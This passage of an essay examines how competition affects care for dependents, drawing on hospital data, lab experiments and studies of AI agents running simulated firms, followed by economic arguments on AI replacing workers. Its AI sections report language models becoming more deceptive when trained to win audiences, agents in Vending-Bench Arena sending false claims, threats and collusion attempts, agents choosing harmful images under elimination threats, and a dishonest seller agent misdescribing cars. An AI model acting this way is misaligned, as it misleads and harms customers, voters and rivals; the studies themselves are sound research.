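A fixed price does little for patients if a hospital has no competitors. Some American states let neighboring hospitals merge in return for limits on their prices or margins. Chun and colleagues compared these mergers with similar unregulated ones. In the areas with the least competition, prices grew 11.1 percentage points less after the regulated mergers, but the share of patients who died within 30 days rose by half a percentage point more. Across all the mergers, the difference in overall deaths wasn't statistically significant. The evidence comes from only seven regulated mergers, but it fits the formula, because such a merger reduces both ε and p − c.

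A higher price doesn't guarantee better care either. NBER's *Exploring Links between Hospital Pricing and Quality of Care* summarizes research in which patients at expensive American hospitals were more likely to survive, but only where hospitals had competitors.

Competition therefore seems to raise care under these conditions:

- Providers can't win business by charging less.
- The price is higher than the cost of treating one more person well.
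- The person who chooses the provider wants good care and can recognize it.
- Another provider is close enough to use.

Heart-attack care in England improved after 2006 under roughly these conditions, even though the patients rarely chose their hospital. Hip and knee patients had a choice, but the price was probably too low. In the 1990s, buyers could see prices and waiting times but not death rates.

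If a provider is paid well and people can't leave, it can earn more by keeping them longer than by treating them better. Mississippi's prisoners stayed about three months longer. Private-equity nursing homes also lengthened short stays, mostly within the first few weeks, when Medicare pays the most.

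## Experiments on people and AI agents that compete

Studies of real hospitals and prisons can rarely isolate the effect of competition, because the institutions they compare also differ in other ways. In a laboratory, researchers can randomly assign people to trade in a market or to decide alone, with similar money at stake. More recently, researchers have put AI agents in charge of simulated firms and observed how the agents treat customers and rivals.

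### A mouse or ten euros

In *Morals and Markets* (2013), the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech let people earn money by allowing a mouse to die. The mice were left over from animal research and due to be gassed. Before deciding, participants watched a video of mice suffocating slowly. If someone chose to save a mouse, the experimenters bought and looked after it.

In an experiment by Falk and Szech, some participants decided alone whether to take €10 or save a mouse's life, and 46% took the money. Others were paired as buyer and seller and bargained over how to split €20. If they agreed, each got their share and the mouse died. In these pairs, 72% of sellers accepted €10 or less. The figure was 76% in larger markets with several buyers and sellers, where prices also fell. Falk and Szech concluded that markets make people more willing to harm a third party.

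The mouse was clearly a dependent, but the comparison was flawed. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, pointed out that people who decided alone did so once, while the pairs bargained ten times and Falk and Szech used the lowest price each seller accepted in any round. The pairs also had twice as much money to divide.

Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir ran a new version in which the victim was a leprosy patient in India. Participants could let the experimenters donate 60 Swiss francs for the patient's surgery, or cancel the donation and take a share of 20 francs. Some decided alone which shares they would accept, and others bargained with a partner. In each group, some did this once and others ten times.

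| Would cancel the surgery for 10 francs or less | One round | Ten rounds, by lowest price | Ten rounds, by median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% | 57.1% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% | 56.6% |

The market made no significant difference in any of the three comparisons, but repetition did. Part of this effect comes from how the results were counted, because a person whose price varies has ten chances to go below 10 francs. About 40% of the people who decided alone for ten rounds gave the same answer every time, and they were no more willing to cancel the surgery than people who decided once. The increase in willingness came entirely from those who changed their answers. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir suggest that making a generous choice in one round may have made some of them feel entitled to make a selfish choice in another.

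Bargaining between two people over 20 francs doesn't involve much competition either, since neither side has a rival. Falk and Szech's larger markets did have rivals, but later work found that prices in such markets can fall even if nobody's morals change.

### Traders who can be replaced

A company that turns down a harmful contract may expect a competitor to take it. Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2020), in *Morals in multi-unit markets*, tested how much this expectation matters. In their markets of five buyers and five sellers, each trade canceled a donation of about €1.50 for measles vaccines. A comparison group decided alone, as often as the others traded, so repetition could not explain a difference between the groups.

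The markets differed in how much one person could trade. In the first, each trader could buy or sell one unit, so a trader who chose not to trade usually saved a donation. The second worked the same way, but with three units each. In the third, any trader could supply or buy everything, so choosing not to trade saved nothing if the others kept trading.

Even the first market lowered concern for the vaccines somewhat. In that market, 16% of participants tried to make trades that would cancel a donation and earn them almost nothing. The share was 32% in the second market and 83% in the third, where the total number of trades was about what would be expected if nobody cared about the vaccines.

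To check whether this happened because the least scrupulous people did most of the trading, Ziegler and colleagues formed groups of people who had all shown a middling level of concern beforehand, and told them so. These groups traded just as heavily. Participants in the third market also thought it more likely that someone else would trade if they didn't, and traded more when they thought so. People rated trading as about equally inappropriate in all three markets, so participants hadn't changed their minds about what was right. They also underestimated how much the other traders cared.

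The owner of a chicken company could reason in the same way. If she cares about what happens to the birds, and not about her own part in it, she achieves little by refusing an order that a rival with empty sheds would fill. She still cares about the birds as much as before, but her concern no longer affects what she does.

### When a better product is on sale

In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) built a market closer to a supermarket. Firms could make a product cheaply and harm a third party, or spend more and reduce the harm. In Switzerland, many consumers kept paying extra for the less harmful product. Ziegler and colleagues report that Swiss consumers made the fair choice 14 percentage points less often in the market than people did when deciding alone, and that the gap was not significant in every analysis.

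Researchers also ran the experiment in China. According to the Tinbergen Institute's *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (2014), Chinese participants showed as much social concern as Swiss participants outside the market, but harmful production was significantly more common in the Chinese markets. A survey of people's values would not have detected this difference.

In a related experiment, Bartling, Valero and Weber gave some consumers higher incomes, and the share of responsible purchases rose. This is direct evidence for Shleifer's hope that people buy more ethical conduct as they get richer, but it covers only people who receive the extra income themselves.

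### Forty-five answers to one question

Experiments on competition and morality can differ in how they define competition and moral behavior and in who takes part. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, measured how much the design matters. They had 45 research teams each design an online experiment with a competitive and a non-competitive version, without seeing one another's plans, and randomly assigned 18,123 people to the resulting 90 groups. The project published all 45 results, so the usual tendency to publish striking findings first doesn't bias its average.

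Competition made behavior slightly less moral on average, by 0.086 standard deviations. If behavior follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from a competitive group would act more morally than one from a non-competitive group about 48% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

Results varied between designs far more than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies between designs with a standard deviation of about 0.17, twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behavior in about three designs out of ten. In their own analyses, the teams found at least suggestive evidence of harm in eight of the 45 experiments and of improvement in two. When Huber and colleagues pooled the designs that other teams had rated in the better half, they found no clear effect.

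An average this small is evidence against the idea that competition generally corrupts people. It is weaker evidence about dependents, because 23 of the designs measured cheating or deception and only nine measured donations to charity, where the loser is an outsider with no say. Results also varied widely between designs, which is a reason for caution about any single one, including the vaccine markets.

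Laboratory sessions with people are short, so a participant who gives too much away earns less but doesn't go bankrupt and lose her customers to a less generous competitor. In simulations with AI agents, a firm can operate for a simulated year and fail in this way.

### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win customers, votes and readers. They used two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and trained them as follows:

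1. The model gets a real product description, a candidate's biography or a news article, and writes two competing messages about it.
2. Twenty simulated people, played by another model with different personalities, compare the messages, explain their thoughts and pick one.
3. Training makes the model more likely to write messages like the one most of them preferred. The loser is discarded.

In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience would think of each message. El and Zou then tested the models on new products, candidates and articles. They used a separate model to check for false or misleading claims, and human raters checked that model's accuracy.

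The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
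| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, a model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention a material. In a post about a bombing, a model put the death toll at 80, while the figure in the source article was at least 78. The trained models also used more populist rhetoric in elections.

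The increases are large relative to the starting rates but small in absolute terms, at most about three messages in a hundred. It is also unclear whether deception produced the wins. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive with almost no gain, and Llama gained readers while its posts became more accurate. Real people did prefer the trained Llama's sales pitches in 56% of 925 comparisons.

The training kept whatever the audience liked, even though nobody wanted the models to deceive. In Alchian's account, markets similarly keep firms that happen to have low costs. The simulated customers saw only the messages, so they could not penalize a seller for a false claim. Health authorities were in a similar position in the 1990s, when they bought hospital care without figures on quality. An audience that could check the product description might have rewarded honesty.

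### Five firms and one product

In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) had five AI-run firms sell the same product for 365 simulated days. Each firm started with 500 in cash and paid 1 for each unit it bought, plus 2 a day in overheads. Fifty simulated consumers each looked at a few firms' prices and bought from the cheapest. A firm that ran out of cash closed for good.

When consumers compared three prices, the outcome depended on which model ran the firms. With Gemini 3 Flash, firms undercut one another until they sold below cost, and 87% went bankrupt. The survivors then charged more than three times the unit cost. With GPT 5.4, 67% went bankrupt. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, no firm went bankrupt, and prices settled at about twice the unit cost. Each figure comes from three runs with 15 firms in total, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the difference between 13 bankruptcies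 with Gemini and none with Claude is unlikely to be due to chance.

Karten and colleagues then added "stabilizing firms", which were told to price above unit cost whatever their rivals did and to learn from their own best days. When each consumer saw only one price, three stabilizing firms out of five were enough to cut the bankruptcy rate to between 13% and 20% for every model. When consumers compared three prices, the Gemini firms needed all five to be stabilizers. When consumers compared all five prices, more than 65% of firms failed even if every firm was a stabilizer. One reason may be that a price just above unit cost doesn't cover overheads.

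The product did not vary in quality and the firms had nobody to look after, so the experiment is only about margins. But a firm that sells below cost can't pay for unproductive care for long, whatever model runs it. Margins could also be high. Karten and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which AI agents formed price cartels or kept prices above the competitive level without any agreement. Such firms would earn rent, which they could spend on care or keep.

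Training can change this behavior. Karten and colleagues trained a small model on the outcomes of simulated markets, and it scored higher than every larger model they tested on their index of stability, honesty, consumer welfare and profit.

They also built a used-car market with 12 sellers and 12 buyers, in which one dishonest agent ran several of the sellers. It described bad cars as good ones and replaced any seller whose reputation fell too far. The agent took less than 5% of the revenue when it ran three sellers. With nine, it still took only 10% to 17%, partly because buyers refused most of its offers, an option that someone who depends on the seller for food and shelter doesn't have.

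### A year of emails between rivals

Andon Labs, the startup behind the AI-run shop in San Francisco, also maintains a simulation called Vending-Bench Arena. Usually four agents run competing vending-machine businesses at the same location for a simulated year. Each starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee and must close after ten straight days of not paying it. The agents can trade inventory and email one another. They are told to make a profit and are given no guidance about honesty.

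*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,583 of these emails, from 20 runs with 13 models. A language model classified each email, and a program compared its factual claims with the simulation's records. By this method, 12.6% of the emails contained false claims, manipulation, threats or attempts to collude, and every run included such emails. Repeating the analysis with two other models as judges gave figures of 11.5% and 10.4%.

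About two-thirds of the problem emails made false claims, and many of these may have been mistakes. In the 218 cases with a summary of the agent's reasoning, the summary confirmed bad intent in only 33, none of which involved false claims. But carelessness is only a partial excuse, because all 137 false claims about payments concerned something the agent could have looked up, and in 73% of cases it had checked its account within the previous simulated day.

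Agents were more likely to send such an email when their stock was low, or when the recipient had recently sent them one. Either condition would raise a 10% chance to roughly 15%. The link with low stock was weaker when other models did the judging. Falling revenue made no detectable difference, although Li and colleagues could measure it for only 196 emails. More capable models were neither more nor less honest.

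All the emails come from competitive runs, so they can't show how often the same models would mislead a partner who wasn't a rival. Competition lowered the businesses' earnings. Twelve of the models had also run a vending business alone, and they averaged $3,076 that way, compared with $1,447 against rivals.

### A market in which harm lost money

The least harmful agents won in the *MemeEconomy* experiment (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026). In each round, an agent read about a real event, chose one of several joke images about it and posted the image to an online community. It earned points, called karma, for upvotes. Some images were harmful because they contained slurs, mocked disabled people or invented claims about public figures. The instructions warned that offensive images had a 30% chance of being removed, which would bring a penalty.

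Ten models competed in a tournament and could see one another's scores.

| Place | Model | Karma | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen3-235B | 74,309 | 21.7% |
| 2 | GPT-5.1 | 71,752 | 21.7% |
| 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68,781 | 23.3% |
| 4 | Mistral Large | 54,465 | 50.0% |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Flash | 53,231 | 29.2% |
| 6 | Mistral Small 4 | 52,913 | 29.2% |
| 7 | Qwen3-32B | 51,886 | 62.5% |
| 8 | Qwen3-8B | 50,827 | 45.8% |
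| 9 | Gemma3-12B | 39,939 | 87.5% |
| 10 | Gemma3-27B | 32,465 | 91.7% |

The ranking alone doesn't prove that good conduct paid, because the top models may also have been better at matching images to communities. The scoring rule is stronger evidence. An image with a base score of b earned 6b in the right community. A harmful image that moderators removed earned nothing and lost 4b. The expected score of a harmful image was therefore

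0.7 × 6b − 0.3 × 4b = 3b

A harmless image with the same base score earned 6b. A harmful image needed twice the base score of a harmless one to break even, but the average harmful image scored only 12% higher. Sakib and colleagues calculate that in a typical event, harmful images would have been competitive only if the chance of removal had been below about 9%.

So good conduct won because the audience gave little extra reward for harm and the moderators punished it often and heavily. A chicken company that raises its stocking density from 14 to 18 birds per square meter faces no such penalty where the law allows 18.

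The agents didn't respond to the penalty as a profit-maximizing firm would. Sakib and colleagues ran each model alone, once under ordinary conditions and once with a much higher target and a threat of elimination. All ten models chose harmful images more often in the second condition, by an average of 15 percentage points. GPT-5.1 went from 39% to 61%. In further tests with three models, the increase came mainly from the elimination rule, which raised the share of harmful choices from 30% to 39% even when it was worded calmly. Simply asking for as much karma as possible did not raise that share, and increasing the chance of removal to 50% did not lower it.

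The models also wrote less about the harm. They called 81 of 92 images harmful when shown them without the game, but mentioned harm or risk for only 49 of the same 92 when choosing under threat. However, when Sakib and colleagues sorted 380 of the harmful choices by hand, they judged 228 to be merely edgy.

Incentives and selection therefore worked against each other in this market. The threat of elimination led agents to choose images that made elimination more likely, so the better-behaved agents would have survived if the losers had gone out of business. In a market where harm is profitable, incentives and selection would both lead to more of it.

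### An experiment with residents to look after

In the AI experiments described here, the competing agents had no dependents to support. They could mislead customers, voters, readers and rivals, most of whom could ignore the message or buy elsewhere. The mouse experiment involved real dependents, but its participants bargained over whether a mouse would live and never had to pay for its upkeep out of a profit margin.

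Researchers could fill this gap by changing the firms in *Agent Bazaar* into care homes. Five agents would each run a home with 20 simulated residents for a year. Every month a local council would place new residents in the home with the lowest fee, and nobody could move out while their home stayed open. Each agent would set its fee and its spending on two kinds of care. Food and medical care would prevent deaths, which would reduce the home's income. Companionship, outings and a choice of meals would raise a resident's comfort score without affecting survival or income.

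The researchers would then vary four conditions:

- **Rivals.** Some homes would have four competitors and others none. The homes without competitors are essential, because a monopolist that cared only about profit would also spend nothing on comfort.
- **Fees.** The council would either take the lowest bid or pay every home the same fixed amount.
- **Information.** The council would either see the comfort scores and use them to place residents, or see only the fees.
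- **Failure.** A home that ran out of money would either close and pass its residents to the others, or have its losses covered.

The last condition, in which the researchers cover all losses, would separate the effects of incentives from those of selection. Suppose two homes of equal size spend £20 and £4 a day on each resident's comfort, an average of £12. If the first home closes and its residents move to the second, the average falls to £4 even though neither agent has changed its policy. If covering losses keeps both homes open and spending still falls, the agents must have cut it.

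Researchers could also put a team of agents in charge of some homes. If one agent planned the shifts, another ordered the food and a third sent the bills, a resident might lose weight for weeks without any of them taking responsibility for it.

The hospital evidence suggests that comfort would be highest with several rivals, a fixed fee well above cost and published scores. It would probably be lowest where homes bid for residents and the council sees only the price. A different result would be a reason to doubt that evidence about human managers applies to AI agents.

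One difficulty is that an agent may, correctly, treat simulated residents as numbers. The experiments involving mice, leprosy patients and vaccines avoided this problem because the harm was real. Researchers could give an agent's choices real consequences too, by donating a small sum to a real charity for every pound the agent spends on comfort. They would have to tell the agents about the donations, and some models might treat the donations as fictional, so it would be worth running the experiment with and without them.

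A second version could more closely resemble the situation of people who live on transfers. The firms would sell ordinary goods and pay a tax that supports the residents. They could spend money lobbying for a lower rate or move somewhere that already has one. The experiment would mainly measure how much each resident receives after several simulated years. Some groups of residents would have a vote on the tax rate and others would not, a comparison that can't be made with farm animals.

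## Would competing AI-run firms squeeze people who no longer earn wages?

AI-run firms could harm people who had lost their wages by buying up the land and energy those people need, by no longer making goods they can't afford, or by lobbying for lower taxes until the state had to reduce its transfers. The firms would probably not house or feed these people, so they could not cut spending on them directly, as a chicken company can with its birds or a care home with its residents.

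### How people could lose income and influence

Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that people are both the main workers and the main customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP. Shops sell coffee because people can pay for it, and people can pay because firms need their work. Firms therefore give people much of what they want without any law requiring it.

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to undo this arrangement in steps:

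1. AI systems become cheaper than workers. A firm can copy them, run them day and night, and avoid the taxes and rules that apply to human staff. Firms that keep people on lose business, and people stop training for jobs they expect to disappear.
2. As wages shrink, so does households' share of total spending. Firms turn to customers who still have money, including other AI-run firms.
3. States come to rely on taxes from AI profits instead of wages. With automated offices, police and armies, they also need less cooperation from citizens, so strikes and protests lose much of their force.
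4. Land, energy and raw materials go to the highest bidders, and fewer of those are households.

The fourth step can hurt people even if their incomes don't fall. If a household can pay $2,000 a year for its electricity and a data center would pay $3,000 for the same amount, the power company earns more by selling to the data center, so the household could go without even if nobody wants that.

In the milder version of this future, people grow richer but own a shrinking share of the economy and have less say in it. In the severe version, they can't afford necessities, although some things, like entertainment, may be almost free. Kulveit and colleagues compare people who can no longer follow or affect economic decisions to cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence". The comparison is about powerlessness, and it leaves out that farmers feed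 cattle because the animals are worth money.

### How far wages could fall

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that AI could push wages below what a person needs to live. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, summarize his mechanisms. Millions of AI workers would compete for the same machines and buildings, so each additional worker would add less output. Land and other inputs in fixed supply would take a larger share of income. AI systems don't need food, so they can work for less than it costs to keep a person alive.

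*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. In this economy, wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing power needed to do the same job. If the computing power needed to replace an accountant could earn $4,000 a year elsewhere, no firm would pay her much more than that.

Wages might rise before they fall. In an illustrative model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow while some tasks still need people, because workers are scarce and the machines they work alongside are more productive. Wages then collapse shortly before AI can do the last tasks. Several years of rising wages would therefore be weak evidence that people were safe.

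Forecasts for the next few years are much milder. In the most extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32% higher by 2030 and wages for cognitive work are 11.5% below what they would be without AI, while other wages grow faster. Many people would have to change jobs, but they would still earn wages. Labor's share of income could also fall almost to zero without pay falling, if the rest of the economy grew fast enough. People without property would be in danger only if pay fell below the cost of living.

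### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine argue that states and large companies care about ordinary people because people bring them money and can threaten their hold on power. AI that replaces workers would remove the first reason. They call this the intelligence curse, after the tendency of some resource-rich states to neglect their citizens.

For a state, schooling, for example, is partly productive care, because it raises wages and therefore tax revenue. Suppose a state spends $100,000 on a child's education and later collects an extra $150,000 in tax. If nobody earns wages, the extra tax is zero. Parents may still want human teachers, as Drago and Laine point out, but a state that cares only about its revenue has no reason to pay for them.

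They also expect states to compete. A country that taxes its AI companies to pay everyone a basic income could fall behind a country that lets them reinvest the money. Corporate taxes brought in only 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, so a state without wages to tax would have to collect far more from companies than states do now. But states rarely go out of business, so selection among them is much slower than among farms, and the pressure would probably come from firms that move abroad or threaten to.

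People might still be able to threaten those in power after losing their economic value, since a vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. Kulveit and colleagues reply that transfers would shift the burden onto the political system. People would need the state for their income just as the state stopped needing their taxes, which would give the state leverage over them. The essay *The benevolence of the butcher* describes an extreme case in which 10,000 people own all the robots and AI systems. The owners could trade among themselves and ignore everyone else. Neither a strike nor a revolt against an army of robots would achieve anything, so a basic income would depend on the owners' goodwill.

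That case assumes that the owners already control the state. In a working democracy, they would first have to persuade voters to give up a payment that most voters received. Drago and Laine also think people can avoid the curse by spreading control of AI widely and strengthening democratic institutions before people lose their bargaining power.

### Would owning shares be enough?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, agree that full automation would make wages collapse, but expect most people to become vastly better off. They point out that people also earn money from investments. They all work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in this conclusion. But their basic point is sound, because someone who owns part of a firm can gain when it replaces its workers, even if she is one of them.

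This does nothing for people who own little or nothing. Even those who own a lot might not keep their position. Before the Industrial Revolution, landed aristocrats owned most of Europe's productive wealth and dominated its governments. They lost most of their influence over the next century or two, in many countries without a revolution.

The aristocrats owned land, but growth came from factories, mines and railways, often built by new firms that reinvested their profits and didn't need to share them with old families. Landowners also knew what a field was worth to a farmer but not what it was worth to a manufacturer, so the manufacturer kept much of the gain. Today's shareholders could have the same problems. An index fund buys listed companies and misses new ones that stay private. Shareholders already know less about a firm than its managers do, and AI managers could widen that gap.

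Small losses in the original owners' share of the economy add up. If their share falls by a tenth each time the economy doubles, it will be 59% of its original size after five doublings and 12% after twenty.

But after five doublings the economy is 32 times larger, so the owners are still about 19 times richer. They would become poorer only if they lost more than half of their share with each doubling. Many descendants of dukes likewise live more comfortably than the dukes did, so the history of the aristocracy is better evidence that owners would lose power than that they would become poor.

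A falling share matters more for things in limited supply. If land prices rise 32-fold, as fast as the economy, owners who are 19 times as rich can buy only 59% as much land as before.

A state could give everyone shares in AI-run firms. *The benevolence of the butcher* objects that shareholders would own the firms in name only if a few people controlled the AI systems themselves. It suggests giving each citizen part of a cryptographic key needed to command those systems, but has no worked-out way to do this.

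### The layoff trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows why firms might keep laying off workers until their customers run out of money, even though those workers are also their customers.

In the model, N identical firms sell the same product, and each chooses the share α of its tasks to give to AI. Automating a task saves s, the wage w minus the cost of AI. Each further task is harder to automate, so once a firm has automated a share α, integrating AI into the next task costs an additional kα.

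A worker who loses her job replaces a share η of her wage with other work or transfers. She would have spent a share λ of the remainder on the industry's product. Each automated task therefore costs the industry this much in sales:

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

The firms divide sales equally, so the firm that automates loses only ℓ/N and its rivals lose the rest. It keeps automating until the next task no longer pays, at

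α = (s − ℓ/N)/k

If all the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss and stop at (s − ℓ)/k. Deciding separately, each firm automates ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k more than that, and the gap grows with the number of firms. A firm's best choice doesn't depend on what its rivals do, so it automates this extra amount even if it knows exactly what will happen to sales. The 1/N appears for the same reason as in Baland and Ferroni's model of shared reputations.

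The table uses a wage of $100 and an AI cost of $30. Displaced workers replace 30% of their wages and would have spent half of the remaining $70 on the product, so ℓ is $35. The integration cost k is $100.

| Number of firms | Tasks automated | Fall in workers' income | Gain in profit, averaged over all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 25% | $6.13 |
| 2 | 52.5% | 37% | $4.59 |
| 7 | 65% | 46% | $1.63 |
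| Very many | 70% | 49% | $0 |

With very many firms, workers lose almost half their income and owners gain nothing. The outcome would be worse if displaced workers found no other income and would have spent all their wages on the product, because the industry would lose $100 in sales for every $70 it saved. If integration also cost nothing, every firm in an industry of two or more would still automate everything and end up $30 worse off per task.

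Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore expect the worst damage in fragmented industries that use very capable AI. They suggest looking at customer support, software services and the back offices of financial companies. In their model, more productive AI makes the problem worse because each firm hopes to take customers from its rivals, but these gains cancel out when all of them try.

In the basic model, only a tax on each automated task fully solves the problem. With seven firms, the tax would be $30 per task, the amount of sales that rivals lose when a firm automates it. A basic income doesn't slow automation, because it adds the same amount to sales whatever a firm does. It does raise living standards in the model, so the model gives no reason to reject it as a way to support people. For someone without wages, the size of the payment matters more than how quickly firms automate.

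The model covers one industry, one period and identical firms. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think these simplifications mostly understate the problem, since layoffs in one industry reduce spending in others. They acknowledge that their measure of welfare leaves out the benefit of cheaper goods. In an extension, owners spend some of their profits on the industry's product, which narrows the gap but usually doesn't close it.

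The basic model treats all other demand, such as purchases by AI-run firms, as fixed, whereas Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms can prosper by selling to one another. If firms still need households as customers, business as a whole would gain from a law that kept household incomes up, and some companies might lobby for it. If firms can do without households, the trap no longer hurts the firms, but people lose a powerful ally because business no longer has that reason to support the law.

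Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that falling profits alongside mass layoffs would be a sign of the trap. They add that layoffs have not yet reached the scale or speed this would require.

### Horses after the tractor

Farm horses are a closer comparison than chickens for people without work. Firms can sell a chicken, but they may have no use for a person who doesn't work. Farmers kept horses for their labor until machines did it for less money.

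Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, gives the figures for the United States:

| Year | Horses and mules on farms |
|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.7 million |
| 1930 | 19.1 million |
| 1940 | 14.5 million |
| 1950 | 7.8 million |
| 1958 | 3.3 million |

The number of tractors rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to nearly 4.7 million in 1954, according to Southeast AgNet (2026). Csorba cites a 1943 study from the South in which using a tractor instead of mules for certain jobs cut operating expenses per acre by up to half.

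Earlier machines did not have this effect. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* points out that a horse could pull 50 times as much on a canal as on a road, yet England still needed horses because people shipped more goods. Railways put long-distance coaches out of business but created so much local carting that the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Engines replaced horses only when they could do nearly all of the horses' jobs.

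The same essay explains why comparative advantage didn't save horses. Suppose that in a day a horse can plow one acre or haul 5 tons one mile (5 ton-miles), while a tractor can plow 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. Each acre plowed means 10 ton-miles less hauling for the tractor but only 5 less for the horse, so the horse should plow while the tractor hauls. The horse's daily acre lets the tractor haul 10 more ton-miles, but if that extra hauling earns $2 and the horse costs $3 a day to keep, the farmer is better off without the horse.

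The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930 as horses disappeared. That wasn't enough to keep horses in use, perhaps because stables, vets and the farmer's own time did not get cheaper. Similarly, cheap AI-made goods would help people who no longer earn wages only if rent and other necessities also became affordable.

Olmstead and Rhode (2001) found in *Reshaping the Landscape* that farmers switched to tractors far faster than people had generally thought, but horses and tractors still shared farms for a long time. Many farmers kept their old animals after buying a tractor. Of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940, only 6% went to slaughter for animal food, although this rose to 49% by 1956. In that year about a third of farms still used horses or mules, but two-thirds of those farms worked them for fewer than ten days. Farmers could keep feeding an old horse out of affection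 or habit, but neither gave them a reason to buy another one.

The comparison between horses and people fails in two ways. The number of horses fell so far because farmers decided how many to breed, while people decide for themselves whether to have children. People can also use AI to do more, whereas horses couldn't learn to drive the tractors that replaced them. The economist Wassily Leontief warned decades ago that workers might lose their work as horses did, but American unemployment has since stayed mostly below its 1982 peak. The decline of horses shows that no economic law guarantees work to those whose labor a machine can replace, but not whether AI will replace people that completely.

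Unlike farm animals, people can own property, vote, sue and organize. A chicken company can reduce a bird's space by changing a number in its plans, but to harm a person who lives on transfers, a firm has to outbid her for something she needs or win a political fight over her income. The farm record is good evidence that firms cut what doesn't pay, but it doesn't show how often they would win such fights.

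### What support would cost in a richer economy

Even firms and voters who care little about people on transfers might support them if it cost almost nothing. Suppose a decent level of support for everyone who needs it takes 10% of today's output, and output then doubles five times, making the economy 32 times larger. The same support would then take 10% ÷ 32, or about 0.3% of output. Paying out as much as all American workers earn now, around 60% of today's output, would take about 1.9% of the larger output.

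The reply is strong, but it depends on the growth coming in time. Output would take 117 years to double five times at 3% annual growth and 13 years at 30%. If wages collapsed early, support would be most expensive just after the state had lost much of its tax revenue.

It also assumes that the cost of the same support doesn't change. The table starts with output of 100 and support of 10, and shows the cost after output has reached 3,200.

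| What happens to the cost of support | Cost | Share of output |
|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 10 | 0.3% |
| A quarter of it is land and energy, whose price rises as fast as output | 87.5 | 2.7% |
| Half of it is land and energy, whose price rises as fast as output | 165 | 5.2% |
| The standard of support rises by half with each doubling | 76 | 2.4% |
| Support keeps pace with output | 320 | 10% |

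Land roughly fits the second and third rows if its supply is fixed and buyers together keep spending the same share of their income on it. Energy prices may rise less, since firms can build more power plants. Even when scarce goods make up half the cost of support, support takes a smaller share of output than it did at the start. But people are at risk if their payments don't rise with that cost. In the third row, a person whose payment never rose could buy only 6% of what she used to.

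Needs may rise as well. People who never have a job need more support than people between jobs, and new medicines may be expensive at first. Rich countries spend a larger share of their output on pensions and health care than they did when they were poorer. Voters chose much of that increase, so it is also evidence that people don't settle for a fixed minimum.

A cost can be small compared with output but large compared with a firm's margin. A tax of 0.3% of sales takes 30% of the profit of a firm with a 1% margin. A firm that can avoid the tax by moving its software to a data center abroad will probably do so or threaten to. Similarly, the EU's draft cage ban would cost cage farms a lot, though it would cost shoppers little.

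If AI-run firms compete their profits away, however, buyers get some of the gain through lower prices, and the owners of scarce things such as land get much of the rest. Land can't move abroad, so a state that taxed it would risk losing less of its tax base than one that taxed mobile firms.

The calculation also treats output as one pool. A country with few AI-run firms and little valuable land might depend on transfers from richer countries, whose voters would have less reason to pay them.

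### Trade with AI systems

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who helped propose the A-corp, argue that AI systems should have the right to own property, make contracts and sue. AI systems with these rights would have more to gain from trading with people than from fighting them. AI-run firms would also need courts to enforce their contracts with one another, so they would have some reason to preserve a legal system that also protects people's property.

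This would help people who have something to sell besides their labor. The horse example still applies to those who have only their labor, because trade can't support a person whose work is worth less than her food and rent. The law also permits most of what Kulveit and colleagues fear. A firm that outbids a tenant for her building, or moves to a country with lower taxes, violates nobody's rights. Property law therefore protects an owner much better than someone who lives on transfer payments, unless that person has a legal right to the payments that is hard to take away.

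### Would aligned AI escape the trap?

Some critics expect well-aligned AI to help people avoid such outcomes. Each person could have an AI adviser that understood the state's budget, warned her about a bill that would cut her income, and helped her organize with millions of others. The complexity of politics and markets would no longer put people at a disadvantage.

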